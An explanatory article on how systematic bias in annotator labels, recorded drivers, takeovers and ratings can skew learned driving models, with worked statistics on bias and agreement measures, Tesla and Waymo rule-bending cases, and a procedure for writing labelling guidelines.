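# Bias in human feedback to learned driving models: how to detect and correct it

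## How human judgments enter a driving model

A learned driving model is a computer program, usually a large neural network, that plans a car's path from camera images and other sensor readings. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and much of what it learns from those examples comes from people. An operator is anyone whose judgment trains or evaluates such a model. Operators include annotators, who label, compare or score driving data at a screen; recorded drivers, whose ordinary driving the model copies; and supervising drivers, who sit behind the wheel while the system drives and take control when they think they must.

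Some of the mistakes operators make average out over enough labels, while others go in the same direction every time. A model trained on judgments with the second kind of mistake develops a skew, a consistent departure from good driving that comes from the people who taught it. Finding a skew requires knowing where each judgment enters the model and also what "good driving" means in the case at hand, which is harder to establish.

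### One stop sign, four kinds of feedback

A car approaches an all-way stop on a quiet residential street. The lane has a painted line across it, a hedge hides part of the sign, and a pedestrian stands on the far kerb.

An annotator working on a still frame from this approach draws a box round the sign, labels it "stop sign", and does the same for the pedestrian with the matching class. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators add boxes, exact outlines and class names to camera images and laser scans to create the "ground truth" from which the model learns. These object labels train perception, the part of the system that identifies and locates objects. Even an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path, may have a detection output beside its planning output,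 as does the model in *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Errors in object labels can affect driving even though the labels contain nothing about how to drive. If annotators habitually skip signs half covered by foliage, the model learns to treat such signs as background and may drive past them.

A demonstration is a recording of a person driving the same approach. Suppose the recorded driver slows to 4 mph, looks both ways and rolls across the line. The recording becomes a long list of pairs: what the sensors registered at each instant, and what the driver did next. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the driver's action from the sensor readings. In the notation of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, training searches for the parameters θ that minimise

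(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

where oᵢ is an observation, yᵢ is the driver's action or path, π_θ(oᵢ) is the model's prediction, and L measures the gap between the two. Nothing in this expression refers to the sign, the law or the pedestrian. A model that reproduces the 4 mph roll exactly has an error of zero, and one that halts at the line does worse.

Behaviour cloning also has a weakness that recording a better driver would not fix. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that the model's errors compound. When the model drifts a little, it reaches positions the recorded driver never visited. It has no example to copy there, so it drifts further.

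Takeovers supply examples from exactly those positions. The model drives under a driver's supervision, and the driver brakes when the car approaches the line too fast. In the method of Kelly and colleagues, the driver then keeps control until the car is back in a safe state, and only the driver's actions during that recovery join the training data. The vehicles of Ren and colleagues save the thirty seconds before and after each takeover, including the paths the model was planning, and the developers treat the last six seconds before the takeover as examples of what to avoid. Both uses depend on when the driver takes over. A driver who brakes a car's length from the line demonstrates a late, hard stop and does not show the model how to slow down earlier. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) write in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that people wait because they are distracted,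 because small errors become visible only after they have added up, or because they increasingly trust the system to recover by itself.

In comparisons and ratings, annotators judge driving that has already happened or that a computer has generated. An annotator might see one car halt at the line for two seconds, another roll through at 4 mph, and a third stop hard with its nose over the line. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), people watched two videos of the same situation and picked the more reasonable driving. For *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of rare road situations from the robotaxi company Waymo, experts scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. Developers use judgments like these to train how the model ranks possible paths. They can fit a reward model, which predicts how a person would score a path, and then train the driving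 model to earn high scores. They can also adjust the driving model directly to make the preferred path more probable relative to the rejected one.

Annotators watching a simulation can judge scenes too rare or too dangerous to stage on a road, but Helou and colleagues point out that they have trouble judging speed and comfort. Ratings can also be used to test a model. Xu and colleagues built the Rater Feedback Score to do this by measuring how closely a model's path matches the paths that experts rated well. If annotators with the same tastes supply both the training comparisons and the test ratings, a skew in those tastes will look like good performance.

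### Why two labels differ

If twenty annotators mark where the car should begin to brake for a sign, they will probably mark twenty different points. It helps to separate the reasons for this spread because they require different remedies.

Part of the error in human judgments is random, as when a hand slips or attention wanders. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Metrologists generally assume that it averages to zero. JCGM defines systematic error as the component that stays constant over repeats or varies predictably. If the labelling tool shows the road from a low camera that foreshortens distance, every annotator may put the braking point too close to the stop line, and asking them again will produce the same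 mistake.

Repeated labels of the same item are enough to estimate random error, because each label is compared with the average of the repeats. Estimating systematic error requires a reference value that comes from a source other than the labels under examination.

A habit is a systematic bias particular to one annotator, such as a preference for braking early or late. Across a large and varied group, these habits may largely cancel out. They will not cancel out if one person labels most of the night scenes, or if everyone in the group learned to drive in the same city.

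Annotators can also disagree without any of them being wrong. A pedestrian on the far kerb may be about to cross, or may be waiting for a friend. One annotator would hold the car at the line and another would let it proceed slowly, and both answers are defensible. As Helou and colleagues write, "there is no objectively best way to drive". Averaging is the right treatment for random error, but it does harm here because the midpoint between waiting and going is a car standing in the middle of the junction. Low agreement alone does not show whether a scene has more than one defensible answer or the annotators were careless.

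### The arithmetic of a biased label

For labels that are numbers, a simple model captures most of this:

label = reference value + annotator's bias + noise

*A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) models how people score video quality. Its algebra, which is not specific to video, gives each person a constant bias and a level of inconsistency that sets how widely the random noise in their scores varies.

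Suppose annotators mark the time gap that a car should keep to the vehicle ahead, and the reference gap is 2.0 s. The annotators share a bias of -0.3 s, so they favour following too closely, and the noise in each label has a standard deviation of 0.5 s. As the number of labels grows, their average tends towards 1.7 s. The standard error, which measures how far the average of n labels typically strays from 1.7 s by chance, is 0.5/√n s if the noise is independent across labels.

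| Number of labels | Standard error | Bias | Typical total error | 95% interval around an average of 1.7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 s | -0.3 s | 0.304 s | 1.60 to 1.80 s |
| 10,000 | 0.005 s | -0.3 s | 0.300 s | 1.69 to 1.71 s |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels cuts the standard error to a tenth but barely changes the total error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared standard error and the squared bias. Neither dataset's interval contains 2.0 s, and the larger dataset only narrows the interval around the wrong value. A model that minimises squared error on these labels will learn roughly their average and follow at 1.7 s. At 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second, the missing 0.3 s shortens the gap by about six metres.

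If the biases are instead personal habits that scatter around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3 s across people, the average bias of ten annotators will typically be about 0.09 s away from zero (0.3 divided by the square root of ten). This holds however many labels each of them produces. With a hundred annotators it falls to 0.03 s. More labels from the same people reduce noise, and more people reduce the effect of individual habits, but neither reduces a bias that everyone shares.

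Li and colleagues show that fitting the model to the labels can only partly identify the annotators' biases. Adding any constant to every reference value and subtracting it from every person's bias leaves the predicted labels exactly the same, so the data cannot determine which set of values is right. The usual remedy is to require that the biases sum to zero. For the annotators above, that would give a "true" gap of 1.7 s and a bias of zero for everyone. The fit can show that one annotator leans relative to the others, but not which way the whole group leans.

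The model's second limit is in how it handles legitimate disagreement. *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016) describes an earlier, fuller version that adds a term for each item's ambiguity, so that annotators aren't penalized when their answers to a confusing scene vary widely. This helps, but the fuller version still assumes that each item has one correct value with answers scattered around it. At the stop sign with the undecided pedestrian, there may be two good answers and no sensible one between them. A soft label at least keeps both, because it stores the share of annotators who gave each answer.

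### Biased against what?

In driving, somebody has to choose the reference value, and the candidates conflict. Yang and colleagues describe driving quality as a trade-off among avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable road, keeping passengers comfortable and making progress. Helou and colleagues add traffic law and the ordinary expectations of other road users, and note that there is no consensus on how to balance all of these. "Objective performance" is therefore several measurements, and the 4 mph roll across an empty junction scores differently on each.

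| Measure | What it counts | The 4 mph roll |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Contact with people, vehicles or objects | No fault, unless a crash follows |
| Law | Breaches of the traffic code | A breach |
| Progress | Distance covered along the route in a given time | Better than a full stop |
| Comfort | Harsh braking, acceleration and swerving | Probably a little better than a full stop |

This conflict has arisen on public roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, covers 53,822 cars with a "rolling stop" function. The software let these cars cross all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was sufficient, and no road into the junction had a limit above 30 mph. Tesla recalled the cars although it knew of no collision, injury or death connected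 with the function. New York law, in the New York State Senate's *Section 146 Stop* (2014), defines a required stop as "complete cessation from movement". California law, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), also specifies where to stop: at the limit line if there is one, otherwise before the near crosswalk, otherwise at the entrance to the intersecting road. A car that halts completely with its nose over the line therefore meets New York's definition of a stop but breaks California's rule on where to stop.

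Whether a recorded driver who rolls through at 4 mph is biased depends on the reference standard, meaning the measure of good driving against which the feedback is judged. Under the traffic code, the driver is biased. Under a standard based on crashes alone, one would need evidence that such rolling causes them. The 2.0 s gap is an example of what a draft vocabulary from JCGM (2023) calls a conventional value, which people assign by agreement for a particular purpose. If the developer had chosen 1.5 s, the same labels averaging 1.7 s would show a bias of +0.2 s, and the annotators would seem timid instead of reckless.

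Combining the measures into a single score still requires someone to choose how much each one counts. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can raise a composite score by exploiting an easy component, and the total won't show what it gave up elsewhere. One alternative is to rank the rules, though someone must choose the ranking too. In the rulebook that Helou and colleagues test, the better of two drives is generally the one whose most serious violation is of a lower-ranked rule.

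### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Once there is a standard, developers can test a model against it in two ways. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) defines open-loop evaluation as replaying recorded expert driving and measuring how closely the model imitates it. The model proposes a path at each moment, but its proposals don't change what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's actions change what follows. If it brakes late for the stop sign, it ends up over the line and has to deal with the cross traffic from there.

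Open-loop tests are inexpensive and repeatable, but a test that scores distance from the recorded path inherits the recorded driver's biases. If the reference path is the 4 mph roll, a model that stops lawfully scores worse. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also notes that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives, and that they test the model only in situations the expert encountered, never in those the model's own errors would create. The Rater Feedback Score reduces the penalty on alternatives by crediting more than one path, but it is still an open-loop measure and replaces the recorded driver's judgment with the annotators'.

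A closed-loop test can score a driving model without comparing it to a recorded driver, but it still needs scoring rules, and somebody must decide whether crossing the line at 4 mph with nobody hurt counts as a pass. Most closed-loop testing is done in simulation for safety, so the results also depend on how realistically the simulated car brakes and how the simulated traffic reacts.

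## Choosing the instructions and whose driving counts

Annotators usually take their reference standard from a written guideline and label clips that someone else has picked. A developer who chooses both the guideline and the clips well can prevent some skew before labelling starts, probably more cheaply than by repairing the labels afterwards. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who write and use guidelines for driving data. One interviewee said that fixing labelling errors caused by budget cuts had cost about three times as much as labelling properly the first time.

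### Perfect agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose five annotators watch clips of cars turning right at a red light where a sign says "No Turn on Red", and mark each turn as acceptable or unacceptable. Under the traffic code, all of the turns are unacceptable.

The first team's guideline is correct, but each annotator independently misses the sign in 10% of clips. Any two annotators agree on 82% of clips (0.9² + 0.1²), but a majority vote of the five is wrong on only about 0.9%, because three people seldom miss the same sign. The second team's guideline is to ignore the sign. The annotators all follow it carefully, so every pair agrees on every clip and the majority is always wrong.

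A manager who compared the teams on agreement alone would keep the second guideline. Overall accuracy might not expose the problem either. If junctions with the sign make up 5% of a larger dataset and the second team labels everything else correctly, its accuracy is 95%. Hiring more annotators would not help, because they would all share the bias. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that results from text data can also be biased when accuracy and agreement are both high.

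Worked examples in a guideline can unintentionally have a similar effect. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examines the instructions behind 14 text datasets. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one short word pattern, which crowdworkers could easily copy. By analogy, if every example of yielding in a driving guideline shows an adult on a marked crossing in daylight, annotators may be slower to apply the rule to a child stepping out between parked cars.

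### What Tesla's annotators have described

The most detailed public accounts of instructions inside a driving company come from people who labelled video for Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). In 2024, Business Insider published two reports based on interviews with them.

For the July report, Business Insider spoke to more than a dozen current and former Tesla employees, all but one of them anonymously, according to Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself, influencers* (2024). They said that annotators examined clips from chief executive Elon Musk's cars meticulously, and that the company gave data from high-profile drivers such as YouTubers "VIP" treatment when it looked for problems to fix.

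For the September report, which concerned road rules, Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former workers, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. Quartz reproduces the main passage, in which seven workers said that Tesla sometimes seemed relaxed about those rules. An unspecified number recalled instructions to disregard signs that banned U-turns or turns at a red light. A former worker thought the aim was for the system "to drive like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules." Futurism describes a separate first-person essay in which an employee at Tesla's site in Buffalo, New York, gave the same account and said that such instructions made colleagues uncomfortable.

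Two working conditions described in the September report could also have affected the labels. A single workflow could contain clips from several countries, each with its own road rules. Tesla used software to set how long an annotator should spend on a clip, and people who consistently took longer risked a poor performance review. An annotator hurrying through a clip from another country may well judge the driving by the road rules of their own.

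In May 2026 Reuters published interviews with nine former Tesla annotators and a former self-driving engineer. Five of the annotators said clips regularly showed FSD speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority. One reported a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Four former employees said new labelling projects often began in response to news reports or social media posts. For example, Tesla started work on railway crossings after news coverage of cars failing to stop at them.

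Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. The accounts are recollections, mostly from unnamed people, and Reuters did not see the videos. Managers restricted which clips each annotator could watch, so nobody interviewed could say how common a fault was across the fleet. Some of the speeding may have had nothing to do with labels, since one annotator linked frequent speeding to "Mad Max", a mode Tesla introduced for more aggressive driving. Above all, nobody compared a model trained under these instructions with one trained without them, so the accounts describe a way skew could enter a model without measuring any effect on Tesla's.

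The reports about VIP drivers and social media raise a problem that correct labels would not solve. Behaviour cloning weights each kind of driving by its share of the training examples. If a favoured group does 1% of a fleet's driving but supplies 20% of the training clips, each of its miles counts about 25 times as much as anyone else's. The model will then tend to fit that group's streets and habits more closely.

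Choosing clips because something went wrong is often sensible, and a failure at a railway crossing deserves attention however the developer heard about it. But a developer who relies on complaints will mostly learn about failures that happen to people who have cameras and social media followers.

### How guidelines cause labelling errors

Tesla's annotators described clear instructions that contradicted the traffic code. In the wider industry, people complain more about vague instructions. For their paper on data quality, Saeeda and colleagues analysed 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK, and sorted the faults that came up most often into 18 types.

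| Dimension | What it concerns | Error types |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the data contain everything they should | Missing attributes; missing feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; omitted edge cases; selection bias; unsynchronised sensors |
| Accuracy | Whether a label matches the scene | Wrong class; badly drawn boxes; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; bias-driven errors |
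| Consistency | Whether another annotator or tool would give the same label | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; ignorance of the purpose; faulty hand-offs; limited review and logging; lack of shared standards; labels that do not line up across sensors |

The authors acknowledge that several of these "errors" are causes of errors. Insufficient guidance was mentioned most often under accuracy, ambiguous instructions under consistency, and missing feedback loops and selection bias under completeness.

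One project described in the interviews asked annotators to label "relevant" pedestrians without defining relevance, and they interpreted the word differently. Another participant complained of guidelines that ran to 140 pages. A guideline that covers every odd case is too long to remember. A carmaker writes the requirements and a supplier passes on part of them, so they may be incomplete or altered when they reach the annotators. Some annotators do not know what the labels are for, and told one machine-learning specialist that they could do better work if they did.

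These faults persist when annotators have no way to report that a rule doesn't fit a scene. They each improvise or they all make the same mistake, and the same happens in the next batch. One team used a list of object classes from the United States that had no entry for trams, so even careful annotators could not label a tram correctly until somebody changed the list.

Vague instructions tend to make raters disagree, which a routine check can detect, but an instruction that is clear and wrong, like the list without trams, produces no disagreement for the check to find.

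The taxonomy records faults that experts brought up, excluding any with three mentions or fewer, so it is a guide to where to look and does not give error rates. It concerns perception labels such as boxes and classes, so applying it to judgments about how a car should drive is a reasonable extrapolation. One author works for Kognic, an annotation company, and three interviewees worked for a supplier of annotations. Such companies have an interest in blaming errors on the customer's guideline instead of the annotator's work. Interviewees from carmakers and research institutes made similar complaints, which makes the finding more credible. The team's guideline study lists the same 20 participants, so its agreement with the taxonomy is not independent confirmation.

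### Should the car bend rules as people do?

Before writing a guideline, a developer has to decide whether "drive like a human" is a legitimate instruction. Waymo has defended something close to it. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), product director Chris Ludwick says the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. One regular passenger once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture.

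Ludwick also pointed out that road rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but a person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would cross the line to go round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes a smaller, technical violation, in which the cars begin to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the road. Most human drivers do this too.

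Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers do. That figure combines miles driven before and after the cars became more assertive, so it cannot be used to tell whether the change was safe.

Musk defended Tesla's rolling stops on similar grounds. Insurance Journal (2022) quotes him as saying that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. The function's speed limit was higher than that, and the recall report to NHTSA stated that entering a stop-sign junction without stopping completely may increase the risk of collision. A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. Fortune's *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (2023) gives examples from the recall notice, including incomplete stops and driving straight on from a turn-only lane.

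There is a practical objection as well as a legal one. A person who rolls through a stop sign relies on having seen that the way is clear. Tesla's function relied on what the software detected. If a hedge hides a pedestrian from the cameras, the software may detect nobody and let the car keep rolling. A car that always stops would have halted anyway, and would have had another second or two to detect the person. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she makes rolling stops herself when it is safe, but does not entirely trust a Waymo to judge the risk. (Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.)

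Teaching an exception through labels makes this worse. Tesla wrote its rolling stop as a function with seven conditions, and could disable it with a software update. If annotators instead mark rolling stops as good driving, the model has to infer the conditions from its examples and may get them wrong. The developer then has no single function to switch off, and has to find the labels, correct them and retrain.

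The case for human-like driving is much stronger for the delivery truck than for the "No Turn on Red" sign. Behind the truck, two rules conflict and the car must break one of them or wait indefinitely, so a developer can reasonably write an exception. At the red light, no other rule requires the turn, and ignoring the sign would break the law just to avoid a short wait. The sign may also be there because the danger is hard to see from the driver's seat. Developers need a much better reason for an instruction to ignore the sign than the fact that people often do.

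### A procedure for writing the guideline

The guideline should begin by naming the standard that annotators will judge driving against, including the jurisdiction and the date of the traffic code. An annotator can apply "the California Vehicle Code, with the exceptions listed below", but "good driving" is too vague. If the clips come from several countries, each should include the rules that apply to it.

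The next step is to rank the rules. Suppose that, from highest priority to lowest, they are to avoid contact with anyone, obey signs and signals, stay within lane markings, avoid obstructing traffic, make progress, and keep passengers comfortable. A car that follows this ranking strictly will wait behind the delivery truck for as long as the truck stands there. Ranking obstruction above lane markings would let the car pass, but it might then also cross the double line to pass a queue at a traffic light. It is safer to keep the order and add a narrow exception that lets the car cross the line to pass a vehicle that has stopped and is not queuing, if the car can see that the oncoming lane is clear for the whole manoeuvre.

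Annotators should also record what is in the scene separately from what the car should do. They should label a sign correctly even if the developer permits an exception to it. Then, if the policy changes, only the judgments about driving need revision.

The instructions should include worked examples of hard cases, preferably in pairs that differ in one respect, such as a parked truck and a truck waiting at a light. The examples should vary in weather, road type and road user so that annotators do not learn an accidental pattern. Each should include the reason for its answer, since annotators will meet scenes that no example covers.

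A pilot then tests the draft guideline. Several people who did not write it label the same clips independently and note which rule they used. Where they disagree, their notes usually show which clause needs rewriting. To catch an instruction that is clear but wrong, someone who has not seen the guideline, such as a specialist in traffic law, should judge the same clips from the reference standard.

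Random clips are a poor way to find rare problems. If a faulty rule affects 5% of clips, a random pilot of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected clip. If it affects 1%, the same chance requires about 300 clips. The pilot should therefore deliberately include rare situations. The instructions will probably need more than one round of revision. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of text annotation, annotators systematically misread parts of the guidelines despite a carefully designed interface.

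Every later change needs a log entry, and every batch of labels needs the number of the version it followed. An interviewee in the guideline study by Saeeda and colleagues described being unable to trace which version had caused which problem. A log for the stop sign and the truck might look like this:

| Version | Change | Reason | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Car must stop fully at a stop sign | First release | 1–40 |
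| 1.1 | Whole car must stop behind the limit line | Annotators split on cars with their nose over the line | 41–75; 1–40 relabelled |
| 1.2 | Car may cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped, non-queuing vehicle | Conflict with the rule on obstruction | From 76; earlier truck clips relabelled |

Without the relabelling, the dataset would contain two standards, and the difference between them would look like disagreement among annotators. Each entry should also name the person who approved the change.

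The developer should keep the same kind of record for the choice of data, noting who selected each batch, from which drivers and places, and why (a random draw, a takeover, a customer complaint, a news story, an executive's request). Recorded drivers should be held to the same standard as annotators, because a guideline that requires full stops will have little effect if the demonstrations come from people who roll through stop signs. It also helps to set aside a random sample of ordinary driving that no one can add to by request. Comparing the training set with that sample shows which drivers, streets and situations the selection has favoured, and by how much.

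## Measuring whether annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Once a guideline exists, a developer can measure inter-annotator agreement by giving the same clips to several annotators and counting how often their answers match. A consistency check tests whether one annotator's answers contradict each other, for example when they see the same clip twice.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's three kinds of reliability. Labels are stable if the same person gives them again later, reproducible if other people give them too, and accurate if they match a given standard. Self-consistency checks measure stability, and inter-annotator agreement measures reproducibility. Neither measures accuracy, so annotators who all follow a faulty instruction can score well on both.

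### Agreement and chance

Suppose two annotators watch the same 1,000 clips and mark each one safe or unsafe.

| | Second annotator: unsafe | Second annotator: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: unsafe | 20 | 20 |
| First annotator: safe | 20 | 940 |

Raw agreement is the share of clips on which the two annotators gave the same answer, (20 + 940)/1,000 = 0.96. Most of this agreement could arise by chance, because each annotator called only 40 clips unsafe. If both had picked their 40 at random, they would both have said "unsafe" on about 0.16% of clips (0.04²) and "safe" on about 92.16% (0.96²), agreeing on about 92.3% in total.

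Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.48

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Raw agreement is 0.96 but kappa is only 0.48 because both annotators called 940 of the clips safe. At least one annotator flagged the other 60, and both flagged 20 of those. If unsafe clips were common, with 480 flagged by both annotators, 480 by neither and the same 40 by only one, raw agreement would still be 0.96, but chance agreement would fall to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.92. Hazards are rare in ordinary driving, so raw agreement is high there almost regardless of how well annotators recognise hazards.

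A second figure that ignores clips both annotators marked "safe" is also useful. In *Annotation of Car Trajectories based on Driving Patterns*, Moosavi, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues (2017) divide the number of items both annotators flagged by the number that at least one flagged. For the clips above, that gives 20/60, or 0.33.

The same gap appears in real data. For *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues had five annotators record the age group, means of transport and other attributes of people in six public driving datasets. Raw agreement was 94.7% for age and 95.0% for transport. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the correction for chance to more than two annotators, was 0.42 for age and 0.84 for transport. More than 90% of the people were adults, so chance agreement was 90.9% for age, compared with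 68.8% for transport. About 1% were children, whom a driving model particularly needs to recognise.

### Why there is no universal pass mark

Textbooks often give a threshold for a "good" kappa, but the thresholds differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that values above 0.6 are generally considered acceptable, while Fleiss called anything from 0.40 to 0.75 fair to good. The two annotators above, with a kappa of 0.48, would meet Fleiss's standard but not the 0.6 threshold. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that the best-known table of thresholds is based on its authors' opinion rather than evidence, and that the number of categories affects kappa.

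The mix of clips also affects kappa, as the two versions of the example show. Adding hazardous clips to the test sample is often sensible, but it will probably raise kappa even if the annotators have not improved. Kappas from different samples are therefore hard to compare.

Sampling error can be large too. A standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.62 for the kappa of 0.48. The interval is wide even with a thousand clips because nearly all the information comes from the 60 that at least one annotator flagged.

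Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, can be very low even when annotators agree closely. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, asked three annotators to judge 204 simulated activations of an automatic emergency brake. On four questions, such as whether the situation was critical, alpha was between 0.64 and 0.71. A fifth question asked whether they agreed with the verdict of an automatic rule. All three gave the same answer for 76% of events, the highest share for any question, yet alpha was only 0.12. They nearly always agreed strongly with the rule, so their answers varied little and many matches would be expected by chance. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), a study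 of text, reports an alpha of −0.043 for scores out of ten, although 92% of the paired scores were within one point of each other.

Pooling can have the opposite effect. For a driving benchmark, three reviewers in *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) listed the acceptable manoeuvres in 1,768 road images, each with an unusual object inserted. Overall alpha was 0.825, higher than in any of the five object categories, where it ranged from 0.692 to 0.817. This is probably because the right answer differs between categories (slow down for a dog, ignore a shadow), so mixing them raises the disagreement expected by chance and makes the reviewers' actual disagreement look smaller by comparison.

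The pass mark for agreement should therefore depend on the task. If missing a hazard is the more serious error, the developer can require a second annotator to confirm at least a set share of flagged clips, and report the share confirmed for each type of hazard.

### Choosing a measure for the task

Cohen's kappa requires two annotators who have both labelled every clip. In a large project, dozens of people may each label a different part of the data. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends it for data with missing answers or unequal contributions. Its formula starts from disagreement:

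α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two labels that different people gave to the same clip. D_e is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The calculation excludes clips that only one person labelled, because they have no pair of labels to compare. For the 1,000 clips above, alpha is also about 0.48.

The developer chooses how to measure the disagreement between two labels. For categories such as "yield" and "overtake", the disagreement is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. For numerical ratings, it is usually the squared difference, so 7 against 8 counts as 1 and 2 against 8 counts as 36. A measure for ordered scales uses only the ranking of the answers, which is safer if the step from "unsafe" to "borderline" may not equal the step from "borderline" to "safe". Tang and colleagues used a distance between sets, which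 treats two reviewers as partly agreeing when their lists of acceptable manoeuvres overlap.

Boxes round objects need a geometric measure. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that two boxes share by the total area that they cover between them:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Suppose two annotators box a distant pedestrian. Both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, but one sits 10 pixels to the right of the other. They share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so IoU is 0.6. The same 10-pixel shift on a bus 400 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.95. A single IoU threshold for all objects is therefore much stricter for small or distant ones.

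IoU applies to one pair of boxes. To score whole images, Nassar, Pavon-Harr and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations With Krippendorff's Alpha*, treated each pixel as an item that an annotator had either boxed or left out, and computed alpha over the pixels. Four professional annotators averaged 0.881 on one set of overhead images but only 0.197 for the bicycles in that set, which the overall figure would have hidden.

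| Driving task | Measure | Figure to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators mark clips safe or unsafe | Cohen's kappa | Share of flagged clips that both flagged |
| Several annotators choose a manoeuvre, with gaps | Alpha for categories | Agreement on each manoeuvre |
| Annotators list all acceptable manoeuvres | Alpha with a distance between sets | Share of identical lists |
| Annotators rate driving from 0 to 10 | Alpha for ordered or numerical scales | Average difference in points |
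| Annotators draw boxes | IoU | Number of objects that only one annotator boxed |
| Annotators mark when a hazard begins | Difference in seconds | Share of marks within a set tolerance |

### What driving datasets report

Published agreement on driving judgments has a wide range, and much of the variation comes from how the annotators worked.

The trajectory study by Moosavi and colleagues is an early example. Seven annotators divided 50 recorded drives into manoeuvres such as merging, turning and slowing down, with two people on each drive. Their average kappa was about 0.44. One person then combined the two sets of marks into a final version, and kappa rose to about 0.60. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because the second figure compares the annotators with somebody who had already seen their marks. The definition of a manoeuvre mattered as well. When a speed change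 of 5 mph was enough to count, the final version had an average of 49 segments per drive, and when the threshold was 10 mph it had 27. (The rule for changes of direction was looser too.)

Later datasets have the same problem with independence. For *nuReasoning* (2026), experts corrected machine-proposed labels, and a second expert audited the result. The paper reports how often the experts accepted the machine's proposals, and states that this is not independent inter-annotator agreement. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) contains 500 hazardous road scenes from Bangladesh. Four annotators each labelled a different quarter of the images, and two reviewers then checked all of them. No image had two independent labels, so the paper gives no agreement figure. A reviewer who starts from someone else's label will probably accept some labels that they would not have chosen themselves.

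Fernández Llorca and colleagues avoided this with moderate effort. All five of their annotators labelled the same 6% of the data, at least 5,400 people and 3,000 vehicles, before dividing up the rest. This exposed differences between annotators early enough to correct them. The annotators disagreed about the age of 519 people, but in only 50 of those cases had all five chosen either "child" or "adult". In the others, at least one had answered "unknown", so they differed mainly over how sure they had to be to choose an age group.

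Some judgments may have no single answer for annotators to agree on. *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of 196 encounters between cars and pedestrians. Between 9 and 24 licensed drivers watched each video and judged, frame by frame, whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car. The dataset keeps every person's answer. Its disagreement score is the share of annotators who did not give the most common answer at that moment. This score averaged below 20% over the encounter in more than 58% of scenes, but in more than 30% of cases it passed 50% at some point. Averaging over the clip hides such moments, which may well be when the driver has to decide whether to brake.

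The most recent measurements of agreement are fairly high, but they come from trained annotators and selected scenes. *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (Agarwal, Chen and Dariush, 2026) reports an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement, for a dataset of risky situations that two experienced drivers annotated. That one figure covers separate labels for the driver's manoeuvre, the road layout, the source of risk and the driver's response, so agreement on one of them could still be weak.

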